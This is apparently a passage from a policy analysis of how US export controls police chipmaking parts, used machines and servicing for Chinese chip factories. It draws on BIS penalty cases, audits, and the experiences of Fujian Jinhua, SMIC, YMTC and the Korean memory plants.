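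Kharon notes that almost all of BIS's chip-related cases in early 2026 involved SMIC. BIS has had plenty of time to look into SMIC's suppliers since listing it in 2020. We can infer little from this concentration about how YMTC or Huawei's factories get their parts.

The cases also become public long after the sales. BIS penalised Exyte almost four years after the last delivery and Coastal almost two years after its last sale. Chen pleaded guilty nearly nine years after the machine was sold. None of the sales with known dates took place after the December 2024 rules, so these cases can't show how dealers reacted to those rules.

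These are all American cases, even though one company is German and several of the deliveries took place entirely within China. BIS cases are unusually easy to find because the agency publishes detailed orders in English, even for a small brush maker. South Korea, Taiwan, Japan, the Netherlands and Germany may have had cases of their own, though there is also a legal reason to expect fewer there. For example, if a Japanese dealer sells SMIC an uncontrolled pump, Japanese prosecutors normally have no offence to charge.

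Taiwan has recently prosecuted a similar kind of resale, though of chips rather than parts for chipmaking machines. Focus Taiwan's *10 indicted for reselling restricted chips to Hong Kong for China* (2026) reports that prosecutors in New Taipei indicted ten people in October 2026, accusing them of passing military-grade American chips to China through Hong Kong. The charges are unproven, but they show that Taiwanese prosecutors are willing to bring criminal cases over goods routed through another territory.

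### Who knew the final user

The cases generally follow the same route. A manufacturer sells to a distributor, the distributor or another intermediary buys for a customer, and the goods end up in a restricted factory. Some sales skip a step, as when Coastal shipped brushes directly. In most of the cases, someone outside the factory knew where the goods were going and could have stopped the sale.

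| Case | Who knew the final user | Check that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Coastal's brushes | Coastal, at least when it shipped directly | Coastal had no formal procedure for checking whether a buyer needed a licence |
| Solventum's contactors | Solventum, which had held a licence for SMIC's subsidiary | Sales continued after BIS suspended part of the licence |
| Exyte's flowmeters and controllers | Exyte's Shanghai affiliate | Staff did not realise that deliveries within China could need a US licence |
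| Dynatex's wafer-cutting machine | Dynatex, Chen and the co-defendant | Dynatex treated the final user as its distributor's concern, and the export papers named a false one |
| GMC's and Jicun's equipment | GMC and Jicun, according to BIS | Not published |

Some manufacturers had information about their buyers. Dynatex had GaStone's name, and Solventum had a licence for its buyer. But a manufacturer can also have no idea where its products end up. The companies that made Exyte's flowmeters may have sold them lawfully to a Chinese supplier without knowing that SMIC would get them. They would have needed the supplier's customer list to find out.

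Distributors have that information, but it may be getting harder to obtain. Until recently, an exporter could require a Chinese distributor to disclose the full names of its customers, the export control lawyer Fisher-Owens told Kharon. Beijing has since instructed Chinese businesses to ignore certain US sanctions, in a dispute over oil refineries. Fisher-Owens expects some distributors to keep cooperating because they need their American and European suppliers, but thinks it will be harder to persuade the rest.

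An unlisted intermediary that buys in its own name can make an honest seller's check useless. GMC and Jicun were not listed when they acquired the equipment, so a seller who looked them up would have found nothing. Refurbishers such as Zhuohai also keep large stocks, so a buyer with no customer yet would not necessarily seem suspicious. Without knowing who sold the machines to GMC and Jicun, and what those sellers asked, one can't tell whether they were careless, complicit or deceived.

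To confirm a delivery, BIS can ask to carry out an end-use check, a visit to see whether the goods are where the buyer said they would be. These checks depend on cooperation. In the notice that listed GMC, BIS also listed an Indian and a Turkish company, partly for obstructing such checks. In China, the checks also need the government's agreement.

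## Whether parts and used machines are policed less than new ones

Parts and used machines could be policed less than new machines in several ways: fewer rules could apply to them, or officials could review and inspect fewer sales, bring fewer cases for the volume of trade, or impose lighter penalties. Fewer rules apply to many parts, but not to used machines. Penalties for cheap goods have been smaller in dollars, but not consistently smaller relative to the goods' value. Inspections and cases are harder to compare because the US figures cover exports of every kind.

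### The Applied Materials settlement

The main benchmark for penalties involving new machines is from February 2026, when Applied Materials and its South Korean subsidiary agreed to pay $252.5 million for supplying SMIC with ion implanters. These machines fire charged atoms into a wafer to change how it conducts electricity. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Applied Materials to Pay $252 Million Penalty to BIS* (2026), the penalty was the agency's second-highest ever and the maximum the law allowed.

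The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea* lists 54 shipments between March 2021 and June 2022, worth $118.5 million, and two attempted shipments worth $3.9 million each. Applied used to build the machines' main modules in Massachusetts and ship them straight to SMIC. In spring 2020 its trade staff expected restrictions and began planning to finish the work in South Korea. BIS told Applied that September that it needed a licence for SMIC, and a manager told employees to go into "hyper drive" on the Korean plan. Workers in Massachusetts then built part of each machine and sent it to South Korea with nearly all the remaining parts. Workers there finished and tested the machine, and Applied shipped it to SMIC.

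Applied's own software blocked shipments to SMIC. Employees overrode the block if a shipment passed a checklist for "substantial transformation", meaning that enough work had been done in South Korea to make the machine Korean. That test comes from customs law and isn't in the export regulations. BIS treated Applied's use of the test as a genuine misunderstanding, but also said the company was under commercial pressure because it feared losing more than $1 billion of business a year. TrendForce, citing Reuters, reports that the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission closed their own investigations without taking action.

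The case also matters for used machines, because the Korean site had previously mainly refurbished ion implanters. If finishing a new machine in Korea didn't make it Korean, refurbishing an old American one there almost certainly doesn't either, whether Applied or a Korean company does the work.

BIS also had far more written evidence about Applied than it would have about a broker who never applies for a licence. Applied requested hundreds of licences for SMIC up to 2023, and the order quotes Applied's internal emails at length.

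### Rules for machines and for parts

A used machine needs the same licence as a new one of the same type. The rules for parts vary, even within one machine. Most modules of Applied's implanters were on the US control list, but one module of the high-current models wasn't. The outer enclosure and the factory interface, which supplied automation and safety features, came from Singapore and were outside US jurisdiction. Applied could therefore send SMIC those two pieces without a licence, but needed one for everything else. The December 2024 rules may have extended the licence requirement to those two pieces for SMIC factories with the Footnote 5 mark, since Singapore isn't exempt.

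The law treats all American goods going to a listed factory alike, so a cleaning brush needs a licence just as an implanter does. The rules are looser for parts made in allied countries and for ordinary parts going to unlisted buyers. McGuire told Congress that country-wide controls leave far fewer opportunities for diversion inside China than controls that depend on the buyer. Most ordinary parts fall only under buyer-based controls, so they are less tightly controlled even where a rule exists.

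Many new machines don't need a licence either, though. SMIC bought 180 machines from Applied between 2016 and 2020 for about $1.4 billion, and most of them needed no licence at the time.

### Licence reviews and inspections

Officials don't review a sale that needs no licence, so ordinary parts get fewer reviews than advanced machines do. When a part does need a licence, the review may hurt its buyer more than it would hurt the buyer of a new machine, who may wait a year for delivery anyway. The US-China Business Council's *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (2026), a survey by a trade group that wants faster licensing, cites BIS's annual reports showing that the average review took 62 days in 2025, up from 38 in 2023, although BIS processed nearly 20% fewer applications. A factory whose machine has stopped can't easily wait two months, so a delay can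 have the same effect as a refusal, and it gives the factory a strong reason to find a dealer who asks fewer questions.

BIS's end-use checks, which are visits to buyers, can also cover goods that needed no licence, according to the International Trade Administration's *China Country Commercial Guide*. Parts therefore aren't exempt, but checks are rare for all goods. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026) counted 642 post-shipment checks for 9.35 million exports to China and Hong Kong in fiscal years 2020 to 2024, or about one in 14,600. The yearly number ranged from 62 in 2022 to 238 in 2023.

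The jump in 2023 followed a policy change. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Has Completed Over 130 China End-Use Checks Since UVL Policy Change* (2024) quotes a BIS official saying that until October 2022 China had not allowed a check for over two years. BIS then began threatening to put companies on the Entity List if it couldn't complete a check within 60 days, and completed more than 130 in the following year. The audit's figures for 2021 and 2022 don't contradict this, because they count checks that BIS had approved and include Hong Kong. The audit doesn't give the number of checks that China refused.

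BIS didn't carry out all the checks it approved. The auditors found 99 still open after months or years, including 23 that officers had never done. In 13 cases with unsatisfactory results, staff had not put the Chinese companies on an internal watch list. BIS managers learned of the backlog from the auditors. BIS accepted the recommendations but disputes the finding that its enforcement was inadequate, arguing that checks are only one part of enforcement.

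At BIS's request, the auditors blacked out what goods the 23 missed checks involved, but they left the values, which averaged about $76,000 and went as low as $3,150. BIS evidently picks some very cheap shipments to check, which is weak evidence that it doesn't overlook small parts entirely.

Visits still work much better for checking machines than consumable parts. An officer can find an implanter and read its serial number, but a focus ring wears out within weeks, so the officer can only inspect the purchase records. BIS picks its targets from shipping records, licence records and intelligence reports. Probably only the intelligence reports would reveal that a broker in South Korea had shipped a used American machine to China without a licence, or that one Chinese factory had passed a pump to another.

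### BIS's staff and budget

In a February statement, the U.S. Department of Commerce (2026) described BIS's enforcement resources as "spread thin". The administration had asked for 123% more money for enforcement in fiscal 2026. Congress raised the budget of BIS as a whole by 23%, according to Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*. For 2027, BIS has requested $450 million, nearly double its previous budget, to hire 290 more enforcement agents and expand its operations abroad, according to Torres Trade Law's *BIS Budget Request FY2027*.

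Money is only part of the problem. At the November 2025 House hearing, McGuire asked for better technical staff, more flexible hiring and more advanced data-analysis tools. Kevin Wolf, a former Commerce official, linked BIS's staffing gaps to federal restructuring and layoffs, according to Medill on the Hill, a Northwestern University news service. He wanted the agency to have more subject experts, Mandarin speakers and people with intelligence experience.

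The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (2026), an earlier audit about Russia and Belarus, found that specialists searched millions of shipping records largely by hand, with spreadsheets. One looked at shipments a year old and another at shipments up to five years old, and most didn't know or use the agency's main guidelines for choosing targets. None had assessed which shipments in their area carried the most risk. The later China audit didn't examine how targets are chosen because this one had, so the same weaknesses probably affect checks in China. They are likely to matter more for parts, since a $2 million implanter is easier to notice in a spreadsheet than $22,000 worth of brushes.

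Small suppliers may also be getting less help with compliance. CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026) notes that penalties are rising while the government's training and outreach have slowed. A large toolmaker has its own trade lawyers, but a firm like Coastal, the Californian brush maker, may learn about a rule only when BIS asks about its sales.

These figures exclude Dutch, Japanese and South Korean officials, who license and inspect exports under their own laws. Even doubling the BIS budget would do little to police sales of Japanese pumps from Japan.

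### Cases and penalties

The table compares the Applied settlement with the cases over cheaper goods, which involved the GaStone wafer-cutting machine and the two Chinese firms that BIS listed in 2025.

| Case | Goods | Value of goods | Penalty | Penalty as a multiple of value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applied Materials, 2026 | New ion implanters | $126.3 million | $252.5 million | 2.0 |
| Dynatex, 2021 | Wafer-cutting machine, probably new | Not known | $469,060 | Not known |
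| Coastal, 2026 | Consumable brushes | $0.4 million | $1.7 million, suspended | 4.2 |
| Solventum, 2026 | Filtration devices | Roughly $1 million | $1.6 million | About 1.6 |
| Exyte, 2026 | Flowmeters and other instruments | $2.85 million | $1.5 million | 0.5 |
| GMC and Jicun, 2025 | Chipmaking equipment, possibly used | Not published | Entity List, no fine | None |

Three of the four 2026 settlements concern cheap goods, so BIS doesn't ignore them. But Applied's implanters account for about 97% of the value of the goods in all four cases.

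Relative to the size of each market, BIS appears to have caught more than ten times as much unlawful trade in machines as in parts. Applied's unlawful shipments were worth about $100 million a year, or 0.4% of the roughly $23 billion that the five largest toolmakers earned in China in 2022. The goods in the Coastal, Solventum and Exyte cases were worth about $1.4 million a year, or 0.03% of the $4.16 billion of parts that China imported under the main customs code in 2023.

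But this comparison is very fragile. Without the Applied case, the rate for new machines would be close to zero. Many of the imported parts weren't American and needed no US licence, and the customs code probably leaves out brushes and flowmeters. A fair comparison would count only sales that needed a licence, and nobody publishes that total. Even a rough rate for used machines is impossible to calculate, because the market's size is unknown and no published case definitely involves a used machine.

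Penalties are easier to judge, and the law is potentially harsher on small parts. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Proposed Charging Letter* (2026) for Coastal puts the maximum at $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the sale, whichever is greater. The fixed amount is higher for any sale worth less than about $187,000. Coastal could have paid up to $6.7 million for its 18 violations, nearly 17 times the value of its brushes, while Applied could have paid at most twice the value of its implanters.

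Penalties depend more on a company's conduct and size than on the type of goods. Exyte reported itself and paid about half the value of the transactions. Bosch also paid about half, a $36 million penalty on $72 million of sales to Huawei, in a case that did not involve chipmaking machines (Morales, 2026, *Bosch to pay $36 million penalty for $72 million in ‘illicit’ sales*). The lawyer Fisher-Owens told Kharon that Applied's penalty shows what BIS does when a company has no real mitigating circumstances, and that BIS may think big companies ignore small fines.

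Applied's penalty was about 1% of its fiscal 2022 revenue, whereas Coastal couldn't afford its much smaller penalty. Applied also faces a three-year export ban if it doesn't pay or complete its audits. Losing access to American parts could hurt GMC and Jicun more than a fine would.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has become tougher in general. Its penalties rose from about $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, according to its *FY2025 BIS Annual Report*. The settlements over cheap goods in the table all came after that change, so we can't tell from them how BIS would have treated similar sales a few years earlier.

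### Why policing should be weaker for parts than for machines

Parts are small, cheap and numerous, and many firms sell them. If a seller can't always tell whether a pump is "specially designed", an inspector is even less likely to know. A part can also change hands several times after a lawful first sale. Together, these difficulties are a good reason to expect BIS to miss a larger share of unlawful sales of parts than of new machines.

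Used machines share only the last of these problems. Many are as large as new ones, and the buyer needs someone to install them, calibrate them and supply parts for years. Few people outside ASML can do that work for an advanced scanner. A seller of critical modules or an engineer called in for a repair may discover an unlawful machine long after the sale. But neither is required to look very hard, and an independent engineer has little reason to report a customer.

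Only a few firms make the most critical modules, such as Zeiss's lenses and the lasers from Cymer and Gigaphoton, so a government could watch them much more easily than hundreds of ring makers. Watching them would help control new modules more than those that dealers take out of retired machines.

Owners sometimes do more than the law requires, as Samsung and SK Hynix reportedly did when they stopped selling old machines. Their caution may have kept more equipment away from restricted factories than any inspection did. But it is voluntary rather than a form of policing, and it could end if the companies' relations with Washington change or storage becomes too expensive.

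Policing is probably weakest for ordinary parts and strongest for complete advanced machines, whether new or used. Simpler used machines sold by small brokers fall in between.

### What a low case count means

Four cases could mean either that few sellers broke the law or that BIS caught few of those who did.

The count is even less informative because BIS generally takes four to five years to investigate and close a case, according to the Russia audit. In the period the auditors studied, BIS opened 290 cases related to Russia and Belarus and closed only seven. If cases over chipmaking equipment move at that pace, unlawful sales made after the December 2024 rules may not lead to many penalties until about 2029.

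Random checks would give a better answer. BIS aims its checks at shipments that look risky, so the results can't be applied to the whole trade. If officers instead checked 300 randomly chosen shipments of parts and found nothing wrong, they could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such shipments were unlawful. Doing the same for used machines and for new ones would bring the total to 900 checks. BIS approved only 642 checks in five years for all goods going to China and Hong Kong.

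Even random checks might not work inside China. In the checks related to Russia and Belarus, officers could not complete 94 out of 676, or about 14%. If officers could not complete a similar share in China and the violation rate were 1%, the unknown cases would far outnumber the violations.

Auditors could learn more by starting with the sellers. They could take a random sample from the sales records of dealers in South Korea, Singapore and the United States, trace each serial number to the final user, and compare the shares of parts, used machines and new machines they could not trace. False customer names would still hide some diversion, but if the untraceable share were much higher for parts than for new machines, that would be good evidence that parts are controlled less tightly.

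BIS will soon receive audits from Applied, which makes machines, and Coastal, which makes consumable parts. Applied must audit its 2026 exports of chipmaking equipment to China and report by July 2027, then do the same for the following year. According to Arnold & Porter, Coastal must share an audit of its own compliance by about January 2027. If BIS published the results, they would allow a first direct comparison between the two kinds of company, although neither company is typical, since both know that BIS is watching them.

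## What happens when parts and repair are cut off

Since 2018 the United States has cut several Chinese chip factories off from American suppliers, or threatened to. These episodes are the best evidence of how much a factory depends on foreign parts and repair, but they are hard to interpret because each factory lost or gained other things at the same time, and most kept some of their foreign suppliers. No large Chinese factory is known to have run immersion scanners for years without ASML, so there is much less evidence for forecasts of what would happen if one had to.

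### Fujian Jinhua in 2018

Fujian Jinhua was a state-backed start-up with a $6 billion factory for DRAM memory chips. In October 2018 its pilot line was making 5,000 wafers a month, and the company was within months of a deadline to start full production of about 60,000 a month, according to Caixin's *The Chipmaker Caught in U.S. Assault on China’s Tech Ambitions* (2018), a republished Bloomberg report. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Addition of Fujian Jinhua Integrated Circuit Company, Ltd to the Entity List* (2018) took effect on 30 October.

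Applied Materials' staff left Jinhua on the day of the announcement, and KLA and Lam recalled their engineers. ASML left within days and abandoned work on a second production line. The Chinese toolmaker Naura kept delivering. Jinhua started looking for equipment in Japan and South Korea, where it could probably have bought much of it legally.

Early in 2019, Silicon UK's *Chinese Chip Giant Fujian Jinhua To Cease DRAM Production After US Ban* cited a Financial Times report that Jinhua would stop production by March because it was running out of imported materials. McGuire says the company nearly went out of business.

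But Jinhua had also lost its source of technology. Its Taiwanese partner UMC suspended their joint development work the day after the listing took effect, and more than 200 of the roughly 300 engineers UMC had sent to Jinhua went home. Jinhua was also fighting American criminal charges over trade secrets. Caixin's *Chinese Chipmaker Cleared in U.S. Criminal Trade Secrets Case* (2024) reports that it was cleared more than five years later.

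Jinhua's machines were nearly new, so worn parts are very unlikely to have stopped it. The case shows how badly a factory that is still learning to make chips needs outside engineers and materials, but it is weak evidence of how long an established factory can last without spare parts. Lu, in *Blacklisted Chinese DRAM maker reportedly producing for Huawei*, relays a later Nikkei Asia report that Huawei engineers had arrived to help restart the plant and convert it to logic chips.

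### SMIC after 2020

American companies needed licences to supply SMIC from late 2020. They stopped maintaining machines at its advanced factories in October 2022, while ASML and other companies from US-allied countries kept maintaining theirs.

SMIC's production of advanced chips grew anyway. AEI notes that it made and sold 7-nanometre chips in 2022. McGuire describes SMIC South, which has China's largest 7-nanometre production line, as completely cut off from US technology, but says allied machines and maintenance have helped factories like it to keep operating, expand and improve their yields (the share of chips that work). According to Nikkei, SMIC still makes its advanced chips on foreign machines it acquired before the controls. Some of these must be American etching and deposition machines, which have therefore been running for years without help from their makers' engineers.

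McGuire takes this as evidence that servicing from allied countries keeps SMIC operating. He may be right, but the same facts also suggest that a large, experienced chipmaker can cope when three of the five biggest toolmakers stop repairing its machines.

SMIC was never completely cut off from American goods, and Coastal's brushes kept arriving until 2024. It could also lawfully buy many parts from Japan. Nobody has published how much of its supply came by each route, or how much its own engineers repaired.

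The controls seem to have hurt SMIC's progress more than its existing production. McGuire estimates that China was two generations behind the leading makers of logic chips in 2019 and is now three. The lack of EUV machines explains most of that, and SMIC would have had the same problem even with plenty of spare parts.

### YMTC after October 2022

The memory maker YMTC is the best test so far of what happens when American companies stop repairing a chip factory's machines, because it was already producing in volume and their engineers left within days.

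Applied, KLA and Lam were withdrawing staff from YMTC, according to *US Chip Suppliers Pull Back From China’s Yangtze Memory*, a Bloomberg report republished by TTNews. SupplyChainBrain's *U.S. Suppliers Halt Operations at Top Chinese Memory Chip Maker*, which summarises Wall Street Journal reporting, says KLA and Lam pulled out dozens of support workers and paused upgrades of YMTC's machines. YMTC also let core employees with US citizenship resign, according to TrendForce's *If U.S. Intensifies Sanctions, Yangtze Memory’s Efforts at Tech Catch Up* (2022). BIS put YMTC on the Entity List in December 2022.

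YMTC had expected some of this and, in the preceding weeks, tried to buy all the equipment and spare parts it could from its American suppliers, Tom's Hardware's *Chip Toolmakers Cut Off China's YMTC* reported. According to the article, nobody outside the company knew whether its own engineers were qualified to install them.

The stock evidently didn't meet all of YMTC's needs. *China’s top memory chip maker YMTC forges closer ties with domestic supplier* cites two people who said YMTC was urgently working with Chinese toolmakers on replacements for parts of its Lam machines. The parts included electrostatic chucks, which hold the wafer in place during etching and deposition. One person called the effort a matter of life or death. YMTC's chairman, Chen Nanxiang, publicly suggested that suppliers should "buy back" machines they couldn't keep running.

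YMTC kept going after Washington tightened its sanctions further, although TrendForce had warned in November 2022 that this might make the company's attempt to catch up "fizzle". By September 2024 YMTC had switched major production steps to machines from the Chinese companies AMEC, Naura and Piotech, but it still relied on key machines from ASML and Lam, according to TechNode's *YMTC advances homegrown chipmaking technology* (2024). Lam's machines were thus still in use almost two years after Lam's engineers had left, which is the clearest published sign that a factory can keep American etching machines running without the manufacturer's help.

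YMTC has since been very profitable. DIGITIMES's *YMTC's high-profile IPO masks three long-term hurdles* (2026) reports revenue of 47.0 billion yuan (about $7 billion) and a net profit of 33.4 billion for the first quarter of 2026. An anonymous source quoted in Global Times' *Two memory chipmakers push ahead with IPOs* (2026) had put revenue at just over 20 billion, but the larger figure is probably better because it is more precise and appeared after the company had begun its share listing. The profit, 71% of revenue, mostly reflects the very high price of memory chips during the AI boom, and even a factory with serious maintenance problems could have made a lot of money that quarter.

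There are other reasons not to read too much into YMTC's recovery:

- State-backed investors put in $7 billion after the cut-off, which few factories could count on.
- YMTC may have kept more foreign supply than the engineers' departure suggests. McGuire, citing the House Select Committee, says it was among the top 30 customers of every major American, Dutch and Japanese toolmaker between 2022 and 2024, although some of those sales came before the cut-off. He also accuses its subsidiaries of helping it get restricted equipment, but he doesn't set out the evidence.
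- YMTC makes NAND flash memory, which stacks cells in hundreds of layers. That takes a great deal of etching and deposition but less of the finest lithography, so its success says little about SMIC's scanners.

### Samsung's and SK Hynix's plants in China

The South Korean companies' Chinese plants faced a milder version of the problem. Until 2025 they had open-ended US permission to import American equipment. That year Washington gave them 120 days' notice that it would withdraw the permission, as TrendForce's *U.S. Revokes China Chipmaking Tool Licenses for Samsung, SK hynix* (2025) explains. It promised to license equipment for keeping the existing plants running, but not for expanding them or moving them to more advanced chips. The Korea Economic Daily expected delays of three to nine months in getting equipment for routine maintenance.

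That would have been serious, because TrendForce expected plants in China to make 30 to 35% of Samsung's NAND in 2025 and 40 to 45% of SK Hynix's.

A year later, in October 2026, Reuters reported that both companies were moving their plants to more advanced chips. They now need to apply for American equipment licences every year. According to 凤凰网科技's *消息称三星、SK海力士升级中国工厂，生产更先进闪存芯片* (2026), a Chinese account of the Reuters report, Samsung is converting its Xi'an plant from chips with about 200 layers to 286-layer chips. It aims to process 5,000 wafers a month in December 2026 and 40,000 a month in December 2027. SK Hynix plans to move its Dalian plant from 192-layer chips to chips with 240 layers or more. Both companies confirmed that work was under way in close consultation with Washington.

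권 (2026), in *삼성전자·SK하이닉스, 中 공장서 첨단 낸드 생산 추진*, points out that these plans don't fit BIS's stated policy of refusing equipment for more advanced production. Reuters' sources said SK Hynix had permission for up to 240 layers, but Reuters couldn't establish how much of the necessary equipment Washington had approved. Wang (2026), in *Samsung, SK Hynix step up China NAND upgrades*, reported for DIGITIMES that both companies were raising equipment spending in China through 2027, even though access to Western machines was becoming less predictable. So the feared shortage of parts either didn't happen or wasn't bad enough to stop the companies investing.

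The uncertainty did hurt Samsung and SK Hynix. YMTC's share of the Chinese NAND market rose from 28% in 2025 to 38.5% in the second quarter of 2026, according to the research firm Omdia, while Samsung's fell from 36% to 33.5% and SK Hynix's from 20% to 17%. Reuters attributes part of this shift to the regulatory obstacles the Korean companies had faced since 2022.

Uncertainty over US export controls may also have helped Chinese toolmakers. In August 2026 Reuters reported that Samsung and SK Hynix had been testing AMEC's etching machines for possible use in their Chinese plants. The tests began about two years earlier, when the companies started to doubt that Washington would keep letting them import American machines, according to China Economic Review's *Samsung, SK Hynix test Chinese chips as hedge against US controls* (2026). They had not led to a decision on wider use. Samsung told Reuters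 it had neither tested AMEC machines for its Chinese factory nor considered doing so, and SK Hynix denied testing them for use in China. These denials contradict the sources on the purpose of the tests but don't rule out tests for another purpose. If the sources are right, the companies began looking for a substitute a year before Washington withdrew any permission.

### Forecasts for scanners without ASML

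Supporters of a servicing ban expect it to do far more damage than any of these episodes did, because China has no good substitute for ASML's scanners. Three forecasts come up most often in the American debate.

McGuire makes the strongest claim. He told Congress that China "likely could not" continue to operate its DUV machines without ASML's servicing, but he gives no figures, source or timeframe. Later in the same testimony he makes a milder claim, that restrictions on servicing would probably degrade China's advanced production. The two claims are quite different, since a fleet that degrades over ten years still operates for most of that time. His government experience may well have given him better information than he could publish, but outsiders can't check it.

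FDD Action's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), a campaign group's endorsement of the bill, says Huawei's existing machines could become obsolete "within a few years" if Washington restricted new machines and ended servicing. The page shows no calculation for this estimate, which rests on the premise that the machines need constant servicing from the engineers who build them. "Obsolete" is also ambiguous, because a machine can become outdated while it still works.

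AEI makes a more technical argument. It says immersion scanners need specialised maintenance about every six months, and that with servicing the Chinese fleet could run indefinitely. It doesn't estimate how long the fleet would last without servicing. The six-month figure is plausible because it is close to the seven or eight months Cymer once gave for its lasers, but a missed service doesn't necessarily stop a machine. AEI also says ASML "often" provides this maintenance, which implies somebody else sometimes does.

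No engineer seems to have published an estimate of how long an immersion scanner would stay accurate without the manufacturer's support. People who have serviced these machines could make a reasonable guess, but most work for ASML or its customers and have good reasons to keep quiet.

The opposing view is that China could get by for a while with what it already has. Charles Shi of Needham told Nikkei that the "huge stockpile of ASML tools inside China has clearly bought them time". AEI estimates that China bought about 90 immersion machines in 2024 alone, so much of its fleet is fairly new. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* describes the reported use of grey-market parts by outside engineers as preparation for this kind of ban.

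This view has gaps too. Shi was talking about time to develop Chinese lithography machines, and a stock of machines doesn't guarantee a stock of spare laser chambers. Nobody outside the factories knows how many critical modules they hold. The outside engineers have also worked while ASML was still available to handle the hardest faults, so their record doesn't show how they would manage without it.

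### An illustration with 100 machines

This example uses invented numbers to show which facts matter most. Suppose a group of factories has 100 scanners, which together need 20 critical modules replaced each year, and has 30 spare modules in stock when all official supply ends. The stock lasts 18 months. If brokers can find 10 modules a year, the stock shrinks by 10 a year and lasts three years.

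If the group also has 10 older scanners sitting idle, and its engineers can take two usable modules from each, it gains another 20 modules.

| Source of modules | Available at the start | Drawn from stock each year | Time before losses begin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock only | 30 | 20 | 18 months |
| Stock and brokers | 30 | 10 | 3 years |
| Stock and stripped idle machines | 50 | 20 | 2½ years |
| All three | 50 | 10 | 5 years |

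Production would continue after the stock of spare parts runs out. Without brokers, a fifth of the remaining scanners would fail each year, so a group of 100 would shrink to 80 after one year, 64 after two and about 51 after three. Stripping failed scanners for parts would slow this decline a lot. If each one yields two good modules, engineers can strip one of every three failed scanners to repair the other two, and the group would lose about seven scanners in the first year instead of 20.

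Brokers make the biggest difference in the long run, because stocks and stripped machines only delay the decline. If brokers steadily supplied 10 modules a year, enough to maintain 50 scanners, the fleet would shrink towards 50 and then stay there. Inspectors would find a trade that small very hard to spot.

The example is too optimistic about the factories in at least one respect, because it treats modules as interchangeable. A spare wafer stage can't fix a scanner with a worn-out laser. Based on Cymer's and Gigaphoton's figures, 100 busy scanners would use between 65 and 120 laser chambers a year, so 30 spare chambers would last three to five months. Unless Chinese firms could rebuild the old chambers or make new ones, the factories would probably run short of lasers long before they ran short of stages or lenses. This is the best reason to expect a ban to work quickly.

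Even before it breaks, a scanner without proper calibration may become too inaccurate for 7-nanometre chips while still printing good 28-nanometre ones. In that case a ban would hurt advanced production first, as its supporters hope.

On the other hand, AI chips need few scanners. AEI estimates that one scanner could theoretically make at most 2.4 million passes over wafers a year. A 7-nanometre wafer needs more than 80 lithography steps, about a dozen of which must be done two to four times, or roughly 100 passes in total. One scanner could therefore handle 24,000 wafers a year. If each wafer yielded 20 working AI chips, a fairly pessimistic assumption, Huawei's reported target of 1.6 million chips for 2026 would require three to four scanners. At a quarter of the theoretical speed, it would require about 14.

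China has several hundred of these machines. A factory group that gave AI chips priority could therefore lose most of its machines and still make AI chips, as long as its best scanners stayed accurate, but it would make fewer phone chips and other products. A servicing ban would limit China's AI chip production only if it made the best scanners less accurate or disabled nearly all the machines.

### What Chinese suppliers can replace

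Chinese toolmakers do best in the kinds of machine that YMTC needs most. In 2025 they supplied over 40% of Chinese factories' etching and deposition equipment and 25% of their measuring equipment, according to industry association figures in Tom's Hardware. They supplied 18% of lithography equipment, mostly machines for old chips and packaging. Their overall share was 35% of purchases, well above ijiwei's figure of 23% of spending, so the exact shares are somewhat uncertain. The ranking of the machine types is more reliable, since industry executives interviewed by Nikkei also identified lithography as the big gap.

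These figures are for whole machines. A company that can build an etching machine can usually make rings and chucks for it, but parts for a Lam chamber also have to match the originals' shape, materials and electrical behaviour. YMTC's search for replacement chucks suggests that this took real effort even for a well-funded customer. No published figure shows how many foreign parts Chinese firms can now replace. Investment gives a rough indication, and Nikkei found two component suppliers, Gopptix and Fortune Precision, expanding their plants next to SMIC's in Beijing.

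SMIC and CXMT both lost a significant share of their output to faulty chips because they used Chinese equipment, according to Nikkei's sources. An executive at a Chinese toolmaker admitted that most local machines still can't match the leading foreign ones. Chipmakers tolerate these problems and even give local suppliers the data and settings from their foreign machines to help them improve. A factory with no other source would presumably accept even lower quality.

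Patience has helped much less in lithography. An executive told Nikkei that one customer had owned an SMEE scanner for a year without getting it to work properly. China's new immersion machines are better, but it still has few of them, and some of their Japanese components would be hard to replace under a wider ban.

### Whether cutting parts speeds up Chinese replacements

Critics of the controls argue, with good evidence, that each cut-off creates customers for Chinese suppliers. Nikkei calculated that the combined revenue of China's five largest toolmakers grew by 473% after 2019, and its sources said the controls had created a "golden era" for them. Before 2022, Chinese chipmakers had little reason to risk their output on unproven local parts. YMTC looked for Chinese chucks only when it could no longer count on Lam's, and by 2025 it was planning a trial production line using only Chinese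 equipment, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's YMTC moves to break free of U.S. sanctions*. Meghan Harris, a former official in the first Trump administration, fears that Chinese toolmakers will become competitive internationally and that American ones may not survive the competition.

Still, China wanted to replace foreign suppliers before the cutoffs began. When the US listed Jinhua in 2018, Beijing already planned for China to make at least 70% of its own semiconductors by 2025. Since the end of 2025, it has required factories to buy at least half the equipment for new capacity from Chinese suppliers, which guarantees those suppliers a market whatever Washington does. Restoring access to American parts and repair would probably slow the replacement of machines that factories already own, but it wouldn't end the policy.

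The argument is most convincing for etching and deposition. American companies lost that repair work, the factories kept running, and Chinese competitors gained customers who taught them how to improve. The argument is less convincing for immersion scanners, because Chinese suppliers have had strong support for years and still can't provide an adequate lens or a proven laser. Cutting off parts and repair for these scanners could do real damage before replacements arrived.

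The effect of a cutoff depends heavily on how much warning the factories get. YMTC had weeks to buy parts, and the Korean companies had months. Chinese chipmakers have known since April 2026 that Congress might end ASML's servicing, and they had been buying ahead for years before that. Li (2026) reports in *CXMT sees tight DRAM supply through 2H26* that CXMT is already speeding up its validation of Chinese-made machines. A sudden cutoff would leave factories with only the parts they already had. A ban that governments debate for a year and then phase in over several months gives factories time to stockpile parts, train their own engineers and test local parts, so it has most of the drawbacks that critics describe and fewer of the benefits.
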